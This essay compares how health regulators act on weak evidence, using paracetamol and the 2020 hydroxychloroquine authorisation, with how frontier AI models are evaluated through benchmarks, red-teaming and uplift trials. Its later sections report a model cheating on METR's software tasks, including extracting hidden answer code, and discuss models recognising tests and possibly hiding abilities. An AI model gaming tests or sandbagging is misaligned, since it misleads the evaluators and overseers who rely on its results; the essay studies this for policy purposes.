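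Hill would have restricted a morning sickness drug on slight evidence because he thought women would lose little without it. A pregnant woman with a high fever can lose a lot by going without paracetamol, because the fever itself may harm the baby and the main alternatives, such as ibuprofen, can damage the baby's kidneys later in pregnancy. The evidence against paracetamol was enough to justify advising women to avoid unnecessary use, as doctors already did, but not telling them to avoid it altogether.

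Evidence published since the announcement has weakened the case for a link. In November 2025 an overview in the *BMJ* rated confidence in the findings of nine systematic reviews as low or very low, largely because few of the underlying studies had accounted for family factors. In January 2026 Francesco D'Antonio and colleagues published a pooled analysis of the sibling comparisons in *The Lancet Obstetrics, Gynaecology & Women's Health*. They found 2% lower odds of autism in exposed children, with a margin of error from 7% lower to 3% higher. If the upper end were true, the drug would account for about one extra diagnosis per 1,000 exposed children. But most of the data came from the Swedish study, so the pooled result shares that study's weak records of who took the drug.

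## Choosing a measure that fits the evidence, and reversing it

Weak evidence can justify changing a drug's label without justifying advice to avoid the drug altogether, as with paracetamol. Officials therefore need to compare several measures before they act.

### From a notice to a withdrawal

Measures against a product range from telling people about a concern to withdrawing the product. In 2020, health authorities used the whole range on hydroxychloroquine. *A temporary regulation to manage an impending shortage* (Kälkner, Sundström and colleagues, 2023) describes several of the national measures.

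| Measure | What it does | Hydroxychloroquine in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reminds people of existing advice or reports a concern | Germany recommended that outpatients receive it only for approved uses |
| Warning | Describes a specific danger | The FDA cautioned against using it for Covid-19 outside hospitals and trials, because of heart rhythm problems |
| Limits for some groups | Restricts who can supply or receive the product | Sweden let pharmacies dispense it only on prescriptions from certain specialists |
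| Temporary pause | Stops use while officials investigate | WHO stopped assigning trial patients to it for nine days |
| Withdrawal | Ends permission to use the product | The FDA revoked its emergency authorisation |

A stronger measure usually prevents more harm if the danger is real and does more damage if it is not. The next table compares three permanent measures, using invented units of harm. The last three columns show the expected gain when the danger has a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of being real.

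| Measure | Harm prevented if real | Damage if not real | Threshold probability | Gain at 10% | Gain at 30% | Gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 1 | 3% | 2.1 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| Limits for some groups | 60 | 10 | 14% | −3 | 11 | 25 |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 40 | 29% | −26 | 2 | 30 |

At 30%, withdrawal passes its threshold, but limits do more than five times as much good. The threshold formula compares a measure only with doing nothing, so officials who have several options also need to compare them with one another. In this example, limits are better than a warning only above 23%, and withdrawal is better than limits only above 43%.

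A measure that is easy to reverse needs less evidence, but officials should ask whether lifting it would also undo its effects. Lifting the pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, for example, did not restore the vaccine's reputation.

A pause makes most sense when an answer is likely soon. US officials could expect more reports of clots within days, but a clear answer on paracetamol and autism was likely to take years, and a pause that long would in practice have been a withdrawal. When better evidence is likely to take that long, a warning or a narrow limit is usually preferable.

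Officials can grade permissions in the same way, from use only in trials, through emergency use, to full approval.

### The hydroxychloroquine authorisation

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile. The law required the agency to conclude only that it was reasonable to believe the drugs "may be effective" and that their known and potential benefits outweighed their risks. The agency had to consider well-controlled trials if there were any, but it did not need proof that the drugs worked.

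The FDA (2020) later described the evidence it had used. Laboratory studies had found that the drugs acted against the virus. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients claimed that those on chloroquine improved more than a comparison group it did not describe. In a French study, 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than an untreated group, but the study was not randomized. China and South Korea already recommended the drugs, and doctors knew their side effects from decades of use against malaria and lupus.

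Other evidence was less favourable. Pulitzer Center's *Former FDA Leaders Decry Emergency Authorization of Malaria Drugs for Coronavirus* (2020) reported that two small Chinese trials had reached opposite conclusions and that a second French study had found no benefit in severely ill patients. Luciana Borio, a former acting chief scientist at the FDA, said doctors had tried hydroxychloroquine against other new viruses without success, despite promising laboratory results. Trump had been promoting the drug since 19 March, but the FDA denied that it was responding to him.

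The FDA limited the authorisation to hospital patients weighing at least 50 kg who could not join a trial. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, on 15 June, mainly because of trial results:

- A Chinese trial with 150 patients found that the virus took about as long to disappear with hydroxychloroquine (a median of eight days) as without it (seven).
- RECOVERY had found no benefit, and the margin of error around its preliminary result, from a 2% lower death rate to a 26% higher one, excluded any large benefit.

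The FDA had also reviewed the Surgisphere paper, but it left the paper out of its reasoning after the retraction.

Another reason for revoking the authorisation was that FDA reviewers found the authorised dose far too low to stop the virus, and a high enough dose would be toxic. The laboratory studies had measured how much drug the fluid around infected cells must contain to stop the virus, but researchers had compared that amount with the total expected in lung tissue, including drug held inside cells. The reviewers counted only the free drug. Their analysis did not depend on new trials, and they could have done much of it in March. Meanwhile, a small Brazilian trial of chloroquine had shown how dangerous high doses could be. According to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a literature review, 16 of 41 patients on the high dose died within 13 days, compared with 6 of 40 on the low dose.

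Later evidence supported the revocation. The review gives RECOVERY's final death rates as 27.0% with hydroxychloroquine and 25.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 trials with 18,540 participants and found no benefit and a 24% increase in serious side effects.

### Effects on supply and on trials

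Most of the rush for the drug came before the authorisation that critics blamed for shortages. Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty*, counted 222,382 new prescriptions at US pharmacies in March 2020, more than seven times as many as in March 2019. The authorisation came on 28 March and covered hospital supplies, not pharmacies. New prescriptions fell to 106,184 in April and were almost back to normal in May.

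Nearly half of the extra prescriptions in March were refills or changes of product for people who already took one of the drugs. Some of these patients were probably stocking up because they feared a shortage. The stockpile may even have helped existing patients by giving hospitals a separate supply.

Sweden dealt with the shortage more directly by allowing only four groups of specialists, including rheumatologists, to prescribe the drugs for pharmacies to dispense. The rule took effect on 2 April and was set to expire after six months. In the Stockholm region, prescriptions rose from 489 in February to 1,639 in March, then fell to 641 in April. Kälkner and colleagues found no rebound when the rule ended. They could not show that the rule caused the fall, since US prescriptions also dropped without a national limit. But it put little burden on lupus patients, who normally see one of these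 specialists.

The effect on trials is also uncertain. David Boulware, who was running Covid-19 trials in Minnesota, told reporters that some patients were refusing to join a trial of another drug, remdesivir, because they might get a placebo when they could get hydroxychloroquine for certain. *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* also reports that emergency access made some patients less interested in trials. But a US government trial of hydroxychloroquine had enrolled more than 400 of its planned 510 patients by the time the authorisation ended.

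Trials also struggled to recruit for other reasons. The Chinese trial with 150 patients had to compete with many other trials for the same people, according to *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019*. A trial among healthcare workers enrolled only 68 of a planned 320, which *Hydroxychloroquine to prevent SARS-CoV-2 infection among healthcare workers* attributes to safety worries and other studies' negative results. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment* argues that premature official statements made recruitment harder whether they favoured the drug or not. Nobody appears to have measured how many patients the authorisation kept out of trials.

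### Whether the threshold, the measure or the missing date was at fault

The low threshold is easier to defend than critics suggested. About a quarter of the hospital patients in RECOVERY died, so if hydroxychloroquine had cut deaths by a fifth, it would have saved 5 patients in every 100. If its side effects killed 1 in 200 (an invented figure), B is 4.5 per 100 and H is 0.5, so the threshold is 10%. Based on past success rates, a new treatment for an infection had about a 23% chance of working. Hydroxychloroquine's record against other viruses was a reason to put its chance lower, but a doctor whose patient could not join a trial might reasonably have put it above 10%.

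The legal test is weak in a different way because "may be effective" does not correspond to any probability. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, asked whose drug the agency could refuse if this evidence was enough. The second half of the test, on benefits and risks, is closer to the threshold formula. But it concerns the risks of the drug itself, so officials could easily overlook a shortage or a delayed trial.

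The choice of measure was the larger mistake. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, because US law lets them use an approved drug for other purposes. BioCentury's *FDA’s authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19 looks like political science* (2020) called the authorisation unnecessary for this reason. The stockpile's chloroquine products did need authorisation, since the FDA had not approved them for any use, but according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020), the agency understood that nobody had distributed them.

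The authorisation also produced almost no useful evidence. By late May the government had sent about 2.4 million treatment courses from the stockpile to state and local authorities. Doctors were supposed to report how their patients fared, but the government had received reports on only 1,763, of whom nearly a third had died. The FDA had no comparison group, so it could not tell whether more or fewer of them would have died without the drug. In RECOVERY, only 1,561 patients were given hydroxychloroquine, but researchers could compare them with 3,155 who were not.

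The government could have sent the stockpile first to hospitals that agreed to enrol patients in one large randomised trial. Instead, many trials were small. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* found 14 unpublished trials with 1,308 patients in total, an average of about 93 each.

The lack of a review date made matters worse. An emergency authorisation lasts until the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the emergency declaration behind it. The FDA has to review it periodically, but did not have to decide by a set date whether to keep the one for hydroxychloroquine. Penn Medicine's hospitals adopted the drug in March, when their intensive care units were full. They stopped using it outside trials on 21 April, after staff read preprints and saw heart rhythm problems in their own patients, as Anesi and colleagues describe. The FDA issued its warning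 three days later but kept the authorisation for another 52 days. If the authorisation had expired after four weeks, on 25 April, the agency would have had to justify renewing it the day after that warning.

### Provisional measures in law

Some laws allow officials to act on weak evidence only if someone then looks for better evidence. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may introduce a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment, as long as it uses the relevant information it has. It must then seek the missing information and review the measure.

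Japan failed this test in 1999, in a case brought by the US. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan made exporters test their fumigation treatment separately on each variety of fruit. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a country must meet all four conditions. Japan had not reviewed its rule in the four years since the agreement took effect, although the Appellate Body considered the missing information fairly easy to collect. The Appellate Body set no standard deadline for review, because a reasonable time depends partly on how hard the evidence is to get. A country can therefore keep a measure for years without reviewing it unless a trading partner complains.

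Under the US accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, the FDA can conditionally approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size. The company, which benefits from the approval, must then run a trial to confirm that the drug helps patients.

The promised evidence often arrives late or is disappointing. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown in 20 cases (43%) that the drug helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven remained unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

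Even a clear negative result may not end an approval quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the FDA's attempt to withdraw approval, and the FDA did not complete the withdrawal until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug.

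The EU's conditional approvals expire after a year unless the regulator renews them. The regulator can therefore check on the promised trial each year, but it can keep renewing the approval. An expiry date works best if officials decide in advance what evidence would justify renewal.

### A decision record

Officials can record the main points of a decision on one page before they act. The table shows what the FDA might have written on 28 March 2020, using only what it could have known then. The probability is a rough judgement, and the measure is the trial-based alternative to the one the FDA chose.

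| Entry | Hydroxychloroquine, 28 March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Claim relied on | The drug reduces deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19 |
| Certainty of evidence | Very low: laboratory studies and small, conflicting studies of patients |
| Probability that the claim is true | 10–20% |
| Cost of supplying it if it does not work | Deaths from heart rhythm problems, shortages for lupus patients, slower trials of other drugs |
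| Cost of withholding it if it works | Up to about 5 deaths per 100 hospital patients who cannot join a trial |
| Measure | Supply hospitals in a randomised trial first, and others only for patients who cannot join one |
| Expiry date | 25 April 2020, unless the FDA renews it and publishes its reasons |
| Finding that would end it | A randomised trial that rules out a one-fifth cut in deaths, or proof that a safe dose cannot reach the virus |
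| Finding that would widen it | A randomised trial that shows fewer deaths |
| Who gathers the evidence | A named official, who reports every week |

The two findings are the most useful entries because officials choose them before they know the results. Choosing them also lets officials see how the evidence could fall short. If no trial on the list is large enough to rule out a one-fifth cut in deaths, officials know on the first day that they need a larger one.

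The expiry date also shifts the burden of proof from those who want to end the measure to those who want to continue it. That suits a measure based on weak evidence, but it would be dangerous if a restriction on a real hazard lapsed because an office was short of staff. For severe hazards, officials can have the date trigger a public review instead of ending the measure automatically.

Officials should keep watching for new evidence after a reversal. Penn's committee stopped actively reviewing a drug when the evidence against it was strong enough, when a definitive trial had appeared, or when doctors had clearly better options. But it still checked on these drugs occasionally. Tocilizumab looked unpromising at first, but the committee brought it back when later studies were more favourable.

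### Uncertainty, reversals and trust

Experiments suggest that officials usually lose only a little trust when they admit to uncertainty, though they often worry that people will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five such experiments in *PNAS* in 2020, with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read a figure alone, and others read it with a numerical range or a statement in words that it was uncertain. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. "Between 10% and 20%" is therefore a better way to express doubt than "there is some uncertainty".

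Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust when the evidence changes. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested this with 328 British adults in a study published in *BMJ Open* in 2022. Half read a confident government announcement about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked, and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government fell 0.34 standard deviations further (margin of error 0.12 to 0.56) among those who had read the confident version, and their willingness to be vaccinated fell further by the same amount. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the confident version would have lost more trust about 60% of the time.

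Honesty about a measure's drawbacks can still make people less willing to accept it in the short term. In a 2021 study in *PNAS*, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague or specific information about a vaccine. Specific information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it reduced trust. An official who will need the public's trust again next year should therefore disclose a drawback, even though hiding it might lead to more vaccinations this month.

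These experiments measured reactions to a few paragraphs, usually within minutes, so they cannot show what happens when an agency changes its advice five times in two years while politicians attack it. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner came a little closer to testing this in *Science Advances* in 2020, with five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in Covid-19 projections could raise support at first, but later reversals could weaken this gain or even reduce trust in science.

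### When reversals cost more than delay

Some critics of fast decisions argue that frequent reversals do more damage than deciding slowly. People who have seen advice change several times may ignore the next change, even if it is right. Two former FDA chief scientists warned that political pressure to endorse unproven drugs threatened public confidence, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Pressure to Endorse Use of Unproven Drugs for COVID-19 Threatens Public Confidence* (2020). Reversals also take a lot of work. Penn's checklist for bringing a drug into use has 18 steps, including writing guidelines, changing electronic records and training staff, and a reversal means redoing several of them.

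Delay also does harm, though people notice it less. Suppose an agency issues ten pieces of advice, each a month earlier than a more cautious agency would. Seven are right, and each prevents 30 deaths by coming early. Three are wrong, and each causes 10 deaths before the agency reverses it. The faster agency prevents a net 180 deaths. The cautious agency does better only if each reversal also causes more than 60 deaths by making people ignore later advice. That is possible during a large epidemic, but anyone who argues for delay on these grounds should give a reason to expect that many deaths. The surveys after the Johnson & Johnson pause found little effect on attitudes to other vaccines.

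The critics' argument is stronger when the evidence stays close to the threshold. An agency that acts when its estimate is above 20% would start or stop a measure every time the estimate moved between 19% and 21%. It can avoid this by setting two thresholds in advance, such as starting the measure above 20% and ending it below 10%. The agency will then sometimes keep a measure that it would no longer introduce, which is reasonable if the measure imposes little burden and changing it is disruptive. For a more burdensome measure, the two thresholds should be closer together.

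## Judging the evidence about an AI model

Reviewers of medical studies mostly agree on how to grade them, but there is no agreed system for grading evidence about AI models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), an appeal to the leading AI research conference, points out that public health experts score evidence with GRADE before using it in policy. The first International AI Safety Report instead relied on its writers' own judgement to choose sources, and included work that had not been peer-reviewed.

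*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that medicine can give priority to randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger, whereas the science of testing AI is immature. It recommends that AI policymakers therefore also use simulations, historical cases and attempts to break the models. This is reasonable, but the more kinds of evidence policymakers accept, the more they need to compare them. GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty are still useful for judging each kind.

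### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead | Main GRADE concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How many of a fixed set of questions a model gets right | The questions leave out practical work, or the answers are online | Indirectness |
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get a model to do when they attack it | The specialists run out of time or ideas before real attackers do | Imprecision, indirectness |
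| Randomised uplift trials | How much better people perform with a model than without it | Few people succeed, and newer models come out before the results | Imprecision, indirectness |
| Simulated tasks | What a model does by itself in a mock setting | The model exploits faults in the test or recognises that it is a test | Risk of bias, indirectness |
| Real incidents | What has gone wrong in use | People report only some cases, and nobody knows how many to expect | Publication bias |

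Indirectness is usually the most serious problem. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. That person would have to choose a method, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result without being caught. Researchers cannot ethically test all of this, so they study something similar but safe, and decision-makers have to judge how much the difference matters. To do that, decision-makers need a written description of the danger they are concerned about. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

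Benchmarks used to be more helpful for ruling out danger than for showing it. A model that cannot answer questions about virology is unlikely to be much help in a virology laboratory, but a model that can answer them may not be much help there either. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Now that models outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, companies can no longer point to low scores as evidence of safety.

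Some benchmarks still help to compare models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks were no longer informative but the hardest still separated better models from worse ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI argued that older benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of everyday results because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. If so, the new benchmark would be less indirect, although OpenAI both wrote it and sells the models being tested.

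In red-teaming, a successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of working. A team that makes 50 independent attempts has a 61% chance of finding nothing, but attackers who together make 500 have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that testers found no jailbreak should therefore state how many people tried, for how long and with what access.

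Real incidents are the most direct evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues want a reporting system for harms that occur after release, similar to those that drug regulators use. Such a system would suit harms that are frequent and individually small, because officials could act on the first few hundred cases and prevent the rest. It would be poorly suited to an attack that could kill thousands of people, because officials would receive the report only after the harm had occurred.

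### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better a person performs with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift for biology novices, using many of the same models, and got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also did better than experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

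In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials they needed.

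The tasks used a harmless virus to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

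On the main outcome, the AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the comparison group, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 2.62. There were nine successes in total, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The two upper limits are the same by coincidence. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But other results also favored the AI group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

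### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial does not show that the models were dangerous. About 19 in 20 novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks, even though the researchers had provided the laboratory, equipment and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these and combine the separate steps into one project, neither of which the trial required.

The trial does not show that the models were safe, either. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Fewer did, and they calculated that with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For the three core tasks together, their pooled model estimates that novices with AI were 1.32 times as likely to succeed, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed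 with the internet alone, between 46 and 155 would succeed with AI. Whether up to 89 more successes would matter depends on who those novices are and what other obstacles they face.

Reviewers using GRADE would initially rate the evidence from this trial as high certainty. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Reviewers might lower the rating one level, to moderate, for the claim that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful at such tasks, because the results are imprecise. For the claim that today's models would not help a determined attacker, they would have to lower it further, probably by two more levels to very low, because the evidence is indirect.

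Much of the indirectness comes from the age of the models. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer ones had replaced all of these by the time the results came out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis published by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, used participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models to investigate why the older models had helped so little.

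They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a collection, a step that needs only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

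Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If all 60 participants had used the right fragments and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Growing the cells and producing the virus would still have been difficult. The analysis is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but measuring that uplift would require a new trial.

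### One scoring rule and three answers

Simulated tasks are faster to run than trials with people, but the results can depend heavily on how testers score them. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its set of over 100 software tasks, some of which take a person minutes and others a full day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

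GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
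|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rule for counting cheating therefore determines whether tasks of that length are above, at or below the model's time horizon.

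Each rule for scoring cheating has a flaw. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model for exploiting a fault in the test, although that skill matters if the concern is that a model could get around restrictions. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as robust.

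METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of competing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent test contributed less to it than readers of the headline figure would assume.

Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem when patients drop out of a trial. In the biology trial, the result for growing cells was statistically significant when the researchers included only people who attended regularly (p = 0.025), but not when they counted dropouts as failures (p = 0.059). Researchers usually handle this by choosing the main rule for counting dropouts in advance and also publishing the results under the other rules. AI testers can do the same. For example, if a company would restrict a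 model with a time horizon above 40 hours, it should decide how to count cheating before anyone runs the test.

### Problems with few parallels in medicine

An AI model, unlike a drug in a trial, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol show substantial awareness of its situation and reason about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability by answering badly. If it hid an ability, even a low benchmark score would no longer be good evidence of safety. The closest parallel is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

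METR found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The cheating was obvious and OpenAI reported other incidents, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because it might have learned to hide them. That concern is legitimate, but if good and bad results both count as warnings, no test result can be reassuring. Testers need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use inside the company, to tell a well-behaved model from a deceptive one. METR says this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers do not normally get before a release.

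A second problem is that people may discover a model's abilities long after its release. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Users improve with practice, and other companies build tools that make a model more useful. A test therefore shows the least a model can do for users with the testers' skill and tools. Doctors rarely discover that a drug is several times stronger than the trials showed, although they do find new uses for old drugs.

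Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence in medicine, where few findings do so within months. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. About seven months later, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly four times as long. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks and both estimates have wide margins of error.

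Trials are too slow to keep up with new models. One of the laboratory trial's organisers writes in the February post for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, whereas the trial took four people more than a year. The organiser suggests running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide. The industry could afford this, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than a leading biology benchmark did. But this approach works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

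Findings that an AI model is dangerous stay useful for longer than findings that it is safe. If a 2025 model could do something dangerous, its successors probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. But a 2025 model's inability to do it is weak evidence about what a model from late 2026 can do. Decision-makers should therefore put an expiry date on findings of safety.

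The last problem is that developers hold most of the data and usually publish it without outside review. Drug companies also run most of the trials of their own products, but regulators can demand the records before approving a drug. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Officials should look for independent evaluators like METR, but METR needs the company's permission to report everything it sees.

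Even the biology trial had ties to the industry. One of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, was set up by leading AI companies and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The registered plan and blinded assessment also make it hard to see how a funder could have influenced the main result.

### How the threshold differs from that for a drug

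Most harms from AI have no known background rate, unlike the clots after a vaccine. The biology trial partly filled this gap by measuring how often novices succeed in the laboratory without AI, which experts had disagreed about. But it did not measure how often attacks occur without AI.

Some researchers use forecasts to estimate how a trial's results translate into real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The predicted increase in likelihood is smaller than the uplift partly because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. This makes the forecasts easier to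 use but not necessarily more accurate, since people who see the same information can make the same mistake.

AI also differs from drugs in that some of the harm it causes is deliberate. A drug's side effects do not depend on anyone's intentions, so a trial's average result is a reasonable guide to the harm the drug will do. With AI, a few unusual users may matter more than the average. If a model has 100 million users and one in 10 million wants to cause mass deaths, ten people pose most of the risk. Officials can learn little about those ten from a trial with 153 volunteers, because the ten may be more skilled or persistent than the volunteers. This is a reason to restrict a model at a lower probability of harm than the average result alone would justify.

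A new AI model can also reach people much faster than a new vaccine. When US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, most Americans had not yet received any COVID-19 vaccine. A company can make a new model available worldwide in a day, so there may be no early group in which problems appear before everyone else is exposed. Developers can create such a group by releasing the model to a small number of users first.

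How easily a developer can withdraw the model may matter most. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can add safeguards or switch it off within hours, and switch it back on if the alarm proves false. But once the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. A drug falls in between, because a regulator can recall it from pharmacies but not from every home.

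The threshold formula shows how large this difference can be. Suppose, in invented units, that withholding a safe model loses 5 and that a dangerous model does 10 of net harm each month it is available. Also suppose that the developer of a hosted model would take two months to notice the danger and withdraw it, while people would keep using published weights for five years.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
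|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by withholding a dangerous model | 20 | 600 |
| Harm done by withholding a safe model | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of danger above which to withhold it | 20% | 0.8% |

The same test results, which suggest a 5% chance of danger, would support releasing the hosted model but not the weights. Published weights also have benefits that a hosted model lacks, such as letting outside researchers study them. If these benefits tripled the loss from withholding a safe model, the threshold would rise to 2.4%, still far below 20%. The threshold would rise much further if equally capable weights were already public, because withholding another set would then prevent little harm.

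### The case against the medical comparison

Critics of the comparison argue, with good reason, that a drug is one substance given for a stated purpose, with a few outcomes to measure, while a frontier model has many uses and its abilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the user. Reviewers who applied GRADE strictly would rate nearly all evidence about the worst dangers as low or very low. Such ratings would not help officials tell a serious warning from a far-fetched one, and opponents of any restriction could cite them as a reason to do nothing.

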